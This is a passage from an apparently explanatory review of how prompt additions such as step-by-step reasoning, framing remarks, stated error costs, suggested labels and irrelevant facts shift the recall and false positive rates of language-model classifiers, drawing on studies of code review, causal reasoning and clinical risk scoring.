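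The filter lowered the average false positive rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Acceptance of buggy code rose slightly in most cases, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

These gains probably overstate how much the filter would help in ordinary code review. It relies on tests that came with the programs, and a team that already had good tests could run them on the code and skip the model's verdict. Without such tests, the filter depends entirely on the ones GPT-4o writes. It also needs code to run, so it can't help the appliance maker, whose model reads customer messages.

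### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning first often corrects a model's hasty verdict, but it causes problems when false positives have to be very rare. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning's Razor* by having models spot unsafe text and answers that the supplied documents do not support. Each model gave its verdict either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The researchers read the probability that the model assigned to each verdict, so they could set the threshold for a positive verdict at any level.

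Reasoning generally raised accuracy, by as much as 11.1% in the models with extra training for these tasks. But when Chegini and colleagues set the threshold to hold the false positive rate at 1%, recall was usually lower with reasoning. In a version of Llama 3 (8B) trained to detect unsafe text, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

Suppose the appliance maker's model had these rates on 10,000 messages, 500 of which report a hazard:

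| | FPR | Recall | Hazards found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, usual threshold | 15.3% | 76.9% | about 385 | about 1,450 |
| Reasoning, strict threshold | 1% | 13.8% | 69 | 95 |
| No reasoning, strict threshold | 1% | 40.0% | 200 | 95 |

A company with enough staff to read 1,800 flagged messages might prefer the first row, but one that can read only 300 should turn the reasoning off.

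This seems to happen because reasoning pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1, even for wrong verdicts. If a harmless message and a real hazard report both have a 99% probability of "hazard", no threshold can separate them. Without reasoning, more of the wrong verdicts had middling probabilities, so a strict threshold could filter them out. A single d′ can't describe this pattern, because reasoning helps at loose thresholds and hurts at strict ones.

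Chegini and colleagues also tracked the probabilities as the models reasoned. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false positives rose similarly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes only cases that ended as false positives, where the probability had to end up high. Comparing the full sets of probabilities with and without reasoning avoids this problem.

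Reasoning did help in some cases. On questions about Covid research, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without, again at an FPR of 1%. It made few false positives on these questions even at its usual threshold. Averaging the probabilities with and without reasoning for each case raised recall to 79.2%. Across the datasets for unsupported answers, this average generally did as well as the better of the two methods.

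Adding an instruction to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain also helped. On one set of chatbot messages, it raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. The FPR was still 1%, so the instruction did more than make the model stricter across the board. Overall, though, direct verdicts still did better at this FPR.

All of this requires access to the model's probabilities. When QwQ-32B instead stated its confidence in its answer as a number from 0 to 100, average recall on unsafe text at an FPR of 1% was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. With probabilities, recall was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Stated numbers are coarse, which makes it hard to set a precise threshold. Someone who can see only the model's text may therefore find that reasoning helps a little. The study covered open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may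 not carry over to the largest current models.

### Causes that are not there

In studies of cause and effect, asking models to reason has sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their threshold for reporting a causal link. The usual task is to read a text and decide whether one event in it caused another. A false positive is a "yes" for two events with no causal link, and researchers call a tendency to make this mistake "causal hallucination". For example, one news sentence reports that a lawyer "argued" that an actress should stay at a clinic until a judge "approves" her placement. A small model concluded that the argument caused the approval.

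In *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023) found this tendency in the OpenAI models of the time. On news sentences from the EventStoryLine collection, GPT-4 correctly identified 94.7% of the causal pairs but also labelled 58.6% of the non-causal pairs as causal. On another collection, where causal pairs were rare, its precision was 6.1%. Gao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this tendency from their training text, since writers often say that one event led to another but seldom mention that two events are unrelated.

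They then added solved examples to the prompt for an older model, text-davinci-003. Some of the examples included written-out reasoning.

| Prompt for text-davinci-003 | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.4% | 32.3% |
| 4 causal and 2 non-causal examples | 92.8% | 61.8% |
| 4 causal and 2 non-causal examples, with reasoning | 97.1% | 58.9% |
| 4 causal and 8 non-causal examples, with reasoning | 76.8% | 37.6% |

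Gao and colleagues conclude that both examples and reasoning make causal hallucination worse. The table supports this for examples, but the false positive rate was about the same with or without reasoning. The mix of examples had a larger effect, though not a simple one. The rate was 81.8% with 2 causal and 4 non-causal examples without reasoning, and 23.0% with 4 causal and 48 non-causal examples.

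Adding only "Let's think step by step" instead lowered accuracy on EventStoryLine, from 74.4% to 32.8% on causal pairs and from 67.7% to 42.4% on non-causal pairs. Both results are below the 50% expected from random guessing, perhaps because some answers gave no clear verdict. On a set of simpler statements, the same line shifted answers slightly toward "yes", raising recall from 41.0% to 47.4% and the false positive rate from 13.6% to 19.3%.

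More recent work puts a number on the tendency. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, define a causal hallucination rate (CHR):

CHR = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

Accuracy on causal pairs is recall, and accuracy on non-causal pairs is 1 − FPR, so the CHR equals recall + FPR − 1. It is positive when the model leans toward "yes", negative when it leans toward "no", and zero exactly when c is zero. A CHR near zero doesn't mean the model is accurate, since answering by coin flip also gives a CHR of zero on average.

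Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, had a CHR of 83.5%, a recall of 94.7% and an FPR of 88.8%. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the CHR to 69.8%, but its average accuracy on the two kinds of pairs also fell, from 53.0% to 51.5%, so it was still close to guessing. Zhao and Yan got much better results by training the model on long written-out reasoning, which lowered the FPR to 37.1% and the CHR to 6.3% and raised average accuracy to 66.0%.

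Some models make the opposite error and miss causal links. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, call this "causal neglect". They tested models on whole documents with equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs. In documents of fewer than 300 words, Qwen2.5-14B found only about 40% of the causal pairs and labeled about 11% of the non-causal ones as causal.

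The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) describes causal neglect as a tendency of Qwen models, which often answer that the text does not contain enough information. Zhao, Yan and Hu suggest that training in following instructions may have made the models cautious. But not all Qwen models show this tendency. On single sentences, Zhao and Yan measured a CHR of 60.3% for the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, a strong lean toward "yes". A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained further with the help of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also leaned toward "yes" in every group of documents that Zhao, Li and colleagues tested.

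In the same document study, asking for step-by-step reasoning made GPT-3.5-turbo lean toward "no". The recall and false positive rate below follow from the accuracy and bias figures that Zhao, Li and colleagues report.

| Document length | Question only: recall / FPR | Step by step: recall / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Under 300 words | 73% / 32% | 44% / 10% |
| 300–600 words | 80% / 40% | 52% / 16% |
| 600–1,000 words | 88% / 59% | 70% / 36% |

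False positives fell, but so did recall. In each row d′ changes by less than 0.1, so this was almost entirely a threshold shift. The shift made the two kinds of error more even for long documents, but for short ones it made a fairly balanced model miss most of the causes.

Zhao, Li and colleagues replace the direct causal question with two others. They ask two models whether the earlier event led to the later one, and then whether the later event would still have happened without it. Each model answers both questions five times, and the method infers a cause only if the combined answers favor the earlier event having led to the later one. In the documents they grouped by length, the average gap between accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs was 11.6 percentage points with this method, compared with 23.8 for GPT-3.5-turbo with the direct question.

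### Common-sense cues

Reminding a model to use common sense may help because models can have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. For example, when someone who lives 50 meters from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there to get their car washed, some models recommend walking because the distance is so short, even though the car has to be there.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a test called SaliTrap from 1,145 questions of this kind. Each asks for a plan or a calculation that depends on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 meters under water. Each question also contains about six prices, distances or other numbers that suggest a calculation. To pass, a model has to point out the impossibility and not produce the plan anyway.

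The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the questions. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, passed 8.8%. While building the test, Wu and colleagues kept questions that strong models had answered wrongly, so these scores don't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

Some models noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. The researchers took such cases from four models and reworded the prompts. When the new prompt stated the problem outright, or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding story, each model answered correctly in more than 90% of the cases. A mild hint to consider whether the task was feasible had the same effect on two of the models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2. The models evidently had the knowledge, but the original wording kept them from using it.

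Wu and colleagues then tried three short additions to the prompt on the full test, with two models:

- an instruction to check first whether the task is feasible
- an instruction to state a verdict on feasibility before going on
- a warning that the question might rest on something impossible

All three raised the pass rate substantially. The simple instruction to check feasibility worked best, and the required verdict helped least. Wu and colleagues suggest that the required verdict was sometimes a routine statement that had no effect on the rest of the answer.

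This is good evidence that a short reminder can help a model use what it knows. It can't show how the reminder affects false positives, because every question in SaliTrap contains an impossibility, so a model that objected to every request would score 100%. Something similar happened when GPT-4o reviewed code. With the longer prompts, it caught every buggy HumanEval program but also rejected most of the correct ones.

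The additions were also more specific than "use common sense". An instruction to check feasibility, for example, specifies what the model should look for. For the appliance maker, common sense could suggest that a smoking toaster is obviously dangerous, or that customers exaggerate, so it is hard to predict which way the phrase would shift the verdicts. None of these experiments tested the phrase on its own in a yes/no detection task.

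Such a test would need to pair every impossible request with a similar one that is possible. The car-wash question could be paired with one from someone who wants to go there only to ask about prices, for whom walking is a good answer. An experimenter could then add "use common sense" to both kinds of request and count how many more impossible ones the model catches and how many more reasonable ones it objects to.

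## Framing, suggested labels and extra answer options

Some prompt additions don't ask the model to do anything, but mention why the task matters, who wrote the material or what an earlier check found. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how such remarks affect models that look for security vulnerabilities in code. They tested harmless code as well as vulnerable code, so their results also show the effect on false positives.

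### Identical code, different remarks

Shahriar and colleagues took 435 vulnerable snippets of C and C++ code and 435 benign counterparts from a public collection. Eight models judged every snippet with a neutral prompt and with each of the remarks below, so only the text around the code changed.

| Subject of the remark | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's security record | A principal security engineer who used to work at Google's Project Zero, which hunts for unknown flaws | A newly hired junior developer |
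| Author's other work | A long-time contributor known for making the code faster | A first-time contributor whose earlier code was inefficient |
| Consequences | Recognizing safe code prevents delays from false alarms | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach |
| Goal | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked the code vulnerable |
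| Earlier checks | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass its security checks |

The models had to reply in a fixed format with an explanation of at most ten words. When the researchers repeated the experiment three times on a subset of the code, the standard deviation of the recall gaps between the two versions averaged 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points could be due to chance.

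### Remarks about consequences

The two remarks about consequences gave very different results in all eight models. With the warning about a breach, GPT 5.2's false-positive rate (FPR) was 21.7 points higher than with the reassuring remark. The gap was 20.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recall was also higher with the warning, by 21.5, 19.9 and 13.6 points respectively.

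It would be easy to conclude that the warning caused the extra false positives, but the neutral prompt shows that it mostly didn't. (Gemini's neutral rate below follows from its precision and recall.)

| Model | FPR, neutral | FPR, reassuring remark | FPR, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 86.0% | 67.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.5% | 48.6% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 80% | 66.7% | 87.3% |
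| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 90.8% | 56.6% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 49.4% | 6.9% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.9% | 17.1% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 38.2% | 12.2% | 42.1% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 83.1% | 42.6% | 69.9% |

The reassuring remark lowered the FPR of every model. The warning raised it in five models, though by only 2.8 points in GPT 5.2, and lowered it in the other three. The reassuring remark also had the larger effect on recall, which on average fell 25.4 points below neutral with that remark and stayed within a quarter of a point of neutral with the warning. An experimenter who compared the two remarks without a neutral version would have wrongly attributed the difference to the warning.

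GPT 5.2 already flagged 86% of the benign code, so a warning had little room to raise that rate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rates for LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen3 had plenty of room to rise and barely did. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate a search for vulnerabilities with the danger of a breach, so the warning adds nothing new, while saving time is a new reason to answer "safe". If so, the warning is close to a redundant detail. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't fit DeepSeek well, since the warning changed that model's answers slightly more than the reassurance did.

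The remarks about the goal had the opposite pattern. Compared with neutral framing, asking for violations raised recall by an average of 16.1 points, while asking the model to verify compliance lowered it by only 3.5. When asked to look for violations, LLaMA 4 flagged 99% of the benign snippets. But the researchers acknowledge that these remarks change the question as well as the tone. Code can break a guideline without containing an exploitable vulnerability, so some of the extra flags may correctly identify guideline violations.

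### Authors and earlier verdicts

Remarks about the author had much less effect on the commercial models than on the open ones. The table shows how much higher the FPR was with the alarming version than with the reassuring one. A minus sign means the alarming version produced fewer false positives.

| Model | Author's security record | Author's other work | Earlier verdict | Earlier checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
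| GPT 5.2 | −5.8 | −3.5 | −10.9 | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.6 | +0.5 | +32.4 | +12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.4 | +0.2 | +5.3 | +16.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +18.4 | +44.6 | +44.6 | +18.9 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +25.1 | +24.4 | −13.5 | +22.3 |

GPT 5.2 flagged more code, both benign and vulnerable, when the prompt said a security expert had written it. It flagged less when the prompt said an earlier analysis had called the code vulnerable. Mistral reacted in opposite directions to "marked VULNERABLE" and "did not pass", though the two remarks mean nearly the same thing. Someone who adds such a remark can't reliably predict which way it will shift the model's answers.

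Changing the author's security record changed some of Claude's verdicts but had little effect on its overall rates, with a recall gap of −0.7 points and an FPR gap of −1.6. Claude caught 12 vulnerabilities only when the junior developer was the author and 15 others only when the expert was, and these nearly cancelled out in recall.

The neutral prompt shows an even larger effect. Claude's FPR was 63.5% with no author, about 78% with the junior developer and about 80% with the expert. Mentioning either author added roughly 15 points, which comparing only the two authors would not show.

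A decent scanner's report is evidence about the code, so a model that reacts to an earlier verdict isn't necessarily making a mistake. But Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models they tested misused this evidence. They think a report that flags code as suspicious should make a model look more closely, and a closer look at benign code finds nothing, so the false positive rate shouldn't rise.

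This argument sets too high a standard for a fallible checker. A checker that is unsure about a snippet should flag it more readily after an unfavorable report, just as it should when a source label suggests many positives, and some of those extra flags will be wrong. In the experiment, every snippet got the same report whether or not it was vulnerable, so the report was uninformative, but the models had no way to detect this.

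The model's explanations are better evidence. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable snippets only when the expert was the author. It named the real flaw in two of them, was partly right in two more and was clearly wrong in five. In one, it reported a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid) that did not exist. It looks more like the model labelled the code vulnerable and then produced a reason than like it inspected the code more closely, though nine snippets from one model are weak evidence for this.

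### Threshold or discrimination

GPT 5.2's recall and false positive rate (FPR) determine d′, which measures how well the model separates items it should flag from items it shouldn't, and c, which is negative when the model is biased toward flagging. With the neutral prompt, recall is 90.1% (z = 1.29) and FPR is 86.0% (z = 1.08), so d′ is 0.21 and c is about −1.18.

| Remark | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
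|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 90.1% | 86.0% | 0.21 | −1.18 |
| Consequences, reassuring | 69.1% | 67.1% | 0.06 | −0.47 |
| Consequences, warning | 90.5% | 88.7% | 0.10 | −1.26 |
| Security expert as author | 94.0% | 90.3% | 0.26 | −1.43 |
| Junior developer as author | 89.6% | 84.5% | 0.25 | −1.14 |
| Earlier verdict "safe" | 90.3% | 88.5% | 0.10 | −1.25 |
| Earlier verdict "vulnerable" | 81.1% | 77.7% | 0.12 | −0.82 |

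The remarks shifted the decision threshold, c, by up to about one unit but had no detectable effect on discrimination, d′. The d′ values differ by at most 0.2, and with 435 snippets of each kind, each value has a standard error of about 0.1.

Shahriar and colleagues draw the same conclusion for all eight models. Across 48 combinations of model and remark, the gap in false positive rate grew by 0.99 points for each point of gap in recall. They compare the remarks to a volume knob because the remarks make a model more or less likely to answer "vulnerable" without making it better at finding vulnerabilities.

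The trouble is that these models could hardly tell vulnerable code from benign code in the first place. Half of the snippets were vulnerable, and precision stayed between about 49% and 55% under most conditions. A precision of 50% on balanced data means that recall and FPR are equal, which is what a coin flip would give. If a model flags 70% of everything at random and a remark makes it flag 90%, recall and FPR must both rise by 20 points. Something close to the volume-knob pattern was almost bound to appear. (Vulnerable and benign counterparts may differ by only a few lines, which would explain why the task was so hard.)

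The experiment shows that the remarks gave the models no new skill, since d′ had plenty of room to rise. But the models had too little skill to begin with for the experiment to rule out that remarks reduce it. Claude's results hint at some reduction, because its recall and FPR moved in opposite directions, which a threshold shift can't cause. With the warning about a breach, its FPR rose from 63.5% to 67.3% while its recall fell from 73.1% to about 67%, so d′ dropped from 0.27 to roughly zero.

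Weak discrimination may also explain why the remarks had such large effects. If the code gives a model little reason to prefer either verdict, a remark can easily change its answer. The differences between types of flaw fit this idea. Changing the author moved recall by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that require following the program's logic, such as a possible division by zero, compared with 8.6 points for flaws with a recognizable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice.

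A fairer test needs a task the models are good at. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models look for errors in step-by-step solutions to math problems. With nothing added to the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B flagged 90.8% of the faulty solutions and 18.5% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2.

The researchers then put a finished exchange, in which the model had already checked and repaired a different solution, before the question. For comparison, they used an unrelated exchange of the same length. The checking exchange lowered the false positive rate (FPR) by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. Compared with no exchange, the response criterion c shifted away from flagging in all 15 combinations. Thirteen of these shifts remained statistically significant after correction for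 multiple tests, but none of the changes in sensitivity (d′) did.

This supports the threshold explanation much better than the code data does, because a loss of discrimination could have been detected here. It isn't conclusive, because the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the one for c, and 13 of the 15 estimates of d′ rose slightly. The direction of the effect may also differ between models. Before the main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri set aside two Gemma models that barely reacted to instructions to be strict or lenient, and in one of them the exchange raised the FPR by 1.6 points.

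A side experiment in the same study provides a counterexample. The researchers added one sentence about what would happen next, for example that another model would use this check to repair the solution. For the two Qwen models, 13 changes in d′ remained significant after the statistical correction, and all 13 were decreases. One added sentence can therefore reduce discrimination in a model that had some to begin with.

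Even a "plain restatement", which is almost entirely redundant, raised the FPR of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 6.8 points. The researchers included it as a control for their strict and lenient instructions. The instruction to be as strict as possible raised the FPR by 12.3 points, and the one to be as lenient as possible lowered it by 1.8 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Saying which error is worse

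The appliance maker might want a lower threshold on purpose, because a missed hazard is worse than a wasted check. It could simply say so in the prompt. Decision theory gives an exact rule for how the threshold should respond, which Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, write as:

p* = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

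The model should flag a case when the case's probability of being positive is at least a threshold, p*. In one example, a university decides whether to offer a student academic support. Unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so p* is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. If the two errors cost the same, p* is 50%. Changing the costs should change only the threshold, not the student's estimated chance of dropping out.

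Yamin and colleagues tested six small open models on 20 kinds of decision in fields such as finance and medicine. Before extra training, the models often chose actions that contradicted the probability they had just stated. They also changed that probability when the prompt included the costs, even though the costs don't affect how likely the outcome is. The paper cites other evaluations in which leading models did better, though imperfectly.

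Most people describe the costs of errors in words rather than numbers, as Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) did in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*. They added a sentence to their prompts saying that wrongly guessing one answer had worse consequences than wrongly guessing the other. They tested two small models, with each answer in turn as the worse one to guess wrongly. One task was to decide whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, where a false positive means accepting a bad sentence. The other was to decide whether a clinical study's abstract supports a claim. The recall and FPR below follow from the precision, recall and accuracy they report.

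| Model and task | No costs: recall / FPR | "False positives are worse" | "Misses are worse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, grammar | 88% / 18% | 89% / 20% | 93% / 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini, clinical claims | 75% / 14% | 74% / 13% | 75% / 14% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), grammar | 55% / 19% | 46% / 33% | 66% / 48% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), clinical claims | 98% / 68% | 93% / 73% | 98% / 73% |

Telling the models that false positives were worse than misses lowered the FPR in only one of four cases, by about one point, and raised it in the other three. Telling them that misses were worse increased recall on the grammar task but not on the clinical one.

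For GPT-4o-mini on grammar, the increase was mostly a threshold shift, since d′ stayed at about 2.0. Llama's d′ on the same task fell from about 1.0 to below 0.5 with either sentence, so the added text mostly made the model worse at the task. Yoon and colleagues got more control over the threshold by having the models compare cases in pairs and ranking the cases by their wins, which lets the user set the threshold anywhere in the ranking.

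Giving models numerical data doesn't prevent false positives either. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models (two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. When the prompt didn't mention costs, the models rated as high risk 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes and 51% to 72% of those who didn't.

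The researchers then told the models how many times worse one error was than the other, using ratios up to 20 in both directions and three phrasings of the sentence. A model should answer "high" more often when a miss goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false positive, and less often when a false positive goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a miss. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing changed in the right direction in both cases. Both were larger models with the original phrasing, and both failed when the researchers reworded the sentence.

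In most of the other combinations, the answers changed with the size of the number, largely regardless of which error it described. Qwen 2.5 (32B) even became less likely to answer "high" as a missed diagnosis became "more serious".

Even a statement that a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad lowered the odds of "high" for the typical patient in all four models, by about 22% to 68%. This shift may have been sensible. People usually treat a missed disease as worse, so if the models' answers already reflected that view, the statement was a reason to answer "high" less often.

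These results are hard to reconcile with the code experiment, where a reassuring remark that mentioned delays from false alarms lowered the FPR of all eight models. Describing a concrete consequence may work better than comparing two errors in the abstract. The models in the code experiment also had little evidence to rely on, and most of them were newer and larger. No experiment has compared the two kinds of sentence on the same task.

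### Suggested labels

People sometimes suggest an answer in the prompt ("I think this one is fine"). Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this on logic puzzles in *Instruction Boundary*. Each puzzle lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true, false or, if the facts don't settle it, unknown. The right answer was "unknown" for half of the puzzles. In one version of the prompt, the researchers added a line suggesting that the answer was "unknown".

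| Model | Overall accuracy, without → with the suggestion | On true and false items | On "unknown" items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.4% → 56.9% | 63.5% → 20.6% | 27.3% → 93.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.2% → 55.1% | 40.1% → 18.7% | 52.3% → 91.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.8% → 51.2% | 37.0% → 4.7% | 66.6% → 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.8% → 50.0% | 21.5% → 0% | 76.0% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 51.9% → 50.0% | 17.9% → 0% | 85.8% → 100% |

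GPT-4o gained 66 points on the "unknown" items and lost 43 on the others. The two groups were the same size, so its overall accuracy rose by 11.5 points despite the loss. For the same reason, the last two models in the table scored 50% by answering "unknown" every time.

With a different mix of items, the same suggestion would have lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. Ling and colleagues report that only about 9% of the items in one of their two source collections are normally "unknown". With that share, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall from about 60% to 27%. The suggestion raises accuracy only when more than about 39% of the items are "unknown".

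If "unknown" counts as a flag, the suggestion raised GPT-4o's recall from 27% to 93%. Its false positive rate is less certain, because the study doesn't report how many of its errors on true or false items were "unknown" answers and how many mixed up true and false. Based on the reported mix of answers, the rate was about 17% without the suggestion and could have been as high as 79% with it.

The suggestion is really a hint, although the study treats it as redundant information. Unlike a neutral detail, it consists entirely of information about the answer. People who suggest an answer have usually looked at the case, so it is reasonable for a model to give the suggestion some weight. In the experiment, the suggestion was wrong for half of the items, and the models had no warning of that. The results therefore measure how far a model follows a suggestion over the answer it would otherwise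 give. GPT-4o evidently gave the suggestion too much weight, since it then missed most of the true and false items it had been getting right.

The multiple-choice version of the test used a different kind of hint, closer to a claim about the base rate. It cited "expert consensus" that most options in such questions are wrong and that most such questions have one correct option or none. With this hint, Gemini 2.0 Flash recognized 84.7% of the questions with no correct option, up from 18.2%, but its score on questions with one correct option fell from 84.9% to 65.3%.

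Solved examples can also suggest a label, though the results are harder to interpret. Ling and colleagues say they added examples with rare answers such as "unknown", but GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 0.6% on "unknown" items and rose from 21.5% to 99.4% on true and false ones, leaving overall accuracy at exactly 50%. Accuracy shifted in the same way for Llama and Gemini.

A model that got a fifth of the true and false items right can't have learned to solve nearly all of them from an example or two, and the study doesn't explain the jump. The researchers attribute the gains from examples largely to a "bias shift", which seems right for the overall scores. GPT-4o did better on both kinds of item with examples (80.7% and 31.5%), so they probably helped it a little with the task itself.

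### Extra answer options

Extra wrong options did much less harm than a suggested label. Ling and colleagues gave the same five models exam questions with up to ten options each and varied how many options they showed. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 84.0% with the shortest lists to 71.3% with the longest. The newer models hardly changed, with GPT-4o going from 98.7% to 96.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 100% to 98.3%. Some decline is expected because a longer list also makes a lucky guess less likely.

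These questions always had a correct option, so the models never needed to say that nothing fit, which is often the most important answer in detection.

Suppose the appliance maker asks the model whether a message reports a fire, a shock or an injury, but forgets to include "none of these" as an option. The prompt then implies that every message reports a hazard, which could lead the model to flag a harmless one.

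Adding a "No correct answer" option doesn't guarantee that models will use it. Ling and colleagues tested their hints on exam-style questions. Their ordinary prompt included an instruction to reply "No correct answer" when nothing fit, but GPT-4o did so for only 28.7% of the questions where that was right.

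## Irrelevant facts and instructions unrelated to the task

The sentence "Honey keeps for years in a sealed jar" has no bearing on whether a toaster is dangerous. Few people would add it to a prompt on purpose, but real cases are full of irrelevant facts. A customer who reports a smoking toaster may also mention her cat, her vacation and the color of her kitchen, and the model has to process all of it.

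### Trivial facts about psychiatric patients

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested whether irrelevant facts change models' scores for a patient's risk of hospitalization. They invented 50 patients, each described by 15 features such as age, hours of sleep, current diagnosis and a depression rating. They then added facts with little or no medical relevance, such as eye color, a liking for chocolate or a preference for Spotify over Apple Music. They did this five facts at a time, up to 50, which gave 11 versions of each patient.

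Four models scored every version five times with each of four prompts, for a total of 44,000 runs. The neutral prompt asked only for a risk score. The other three asked the model to use formal causal logic, consider the personal consequences, or judge as a clinical expert would.

For each version of a patient, the researchers averaged the five scores and took the absolute difference from the average for the version with no trivial facts. They then tested whether this difference kept growing as they added more facts. The table gives the p-values, the probability of growth this strong by chance if the number of facts made no difference. Because there were 11 tests per model, a p-value had to be below about 0.0045 to count as significant.

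| Model | Neutral | Clinical judgment | Human impact | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.183 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.012 | 0.603 | 0.999 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.954 | 0.005 | 0.673 |

Eight of the 16 results are significant: four for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama, one for Claude and none for Gemini, though one of Gemini's comes very close. Panda and colleagues report a significant effect across all models and prompts in their abstract, but their table contradicts this.

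The p-value here can be high even if the trivial facts affected a model's scores. If the scores jumped with the first five facts and then stayed level, there would be no further growth to detect. In all four models, the largest jump came with the first five facts.

Some of that jump would appear even if the facts had no effect. The version without trivial facts is compared with itself, so its change is exactly zero, while any other set of runs will differ from it by chance. If a model's score for the same patient varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, two averages of five runs will differ by about half a point on average, even with nothing added to the profile. A second set of runs on the unchanged profiles would have shown how much of the jump was noise. The growth after the first five facts is better evidence of an effect, at least for GPT-4o mini and Llama.

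### Whether the risk scores rose

The main tests can't show whether the scores went up, because they treat a rise and a fall alike. If one patient's score goes from 4 to 5 and another's from 5 to 4, the average score stays the same, but the average absolute change is one point.

The models also output a figure for how much each fact contributed to the score. In these figures, donating blood lowered the risk by 0.2 and being bilingual lowered it by 0.5, while using public transportation raised it by 0.1 and having a driver's license raised it by 0.5. The sizes and sometimes the signs of these contributions differed between patients. Panda and colleagues caution that the figures may not reflect what produced the scores.

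Some of the changes in the answers may also have been reasonable, since the list of "clinically insignificant" facts includes exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist might well ask about.

The logical prompt produced the most movement on average. The researchers suggest this is because it required the models to assign a number to every feature. That seems doubtful, since the clinical-judgment prompt also required the contributions to add up exactly and produced the least movement.

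A false-positive rate (FPR) cannot be calculated from this study. The patients are invented and have no hospitalization outcomes, so it is impossible to tell whether a score that moves from 4 to 5 has become more or less accurate. Calculating an FPR would require real records with known outcomes and a cutoff above which a score counts as a flag.

But random movement in both directions can still add false positives. Suppose that chatter in the customers' messages pushes the appliance maker's model up or down at random, with a standard deviation half as large as that of the evidence within each group. Both bell curves become about 12% wider, while their averages and the threshold stay the same. In the invented example, d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.22, the FPR rises from 20% to about 23%, and recall falls from 70% to 68%. On 10,000 messages, the model produces about 245 more false positives and finds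 10 fewer hazards. False positives increase without any new bias toward "yes" because more harmless messages are just below the threshold than just above it, so random pushes move more of them up across it than down.

There is little other medical evidence on the effect of added facts. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested rewording and reordering, which can't isolate the effect of added content. The review also cites RAmBLA, a 2024 framework that includes a test with distracting sentences added to clinical questions. In that test, performance fell by 20% for LLaMA2-7B and by 38% for Mistral, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable.

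### Irrelevant sentences in math problems

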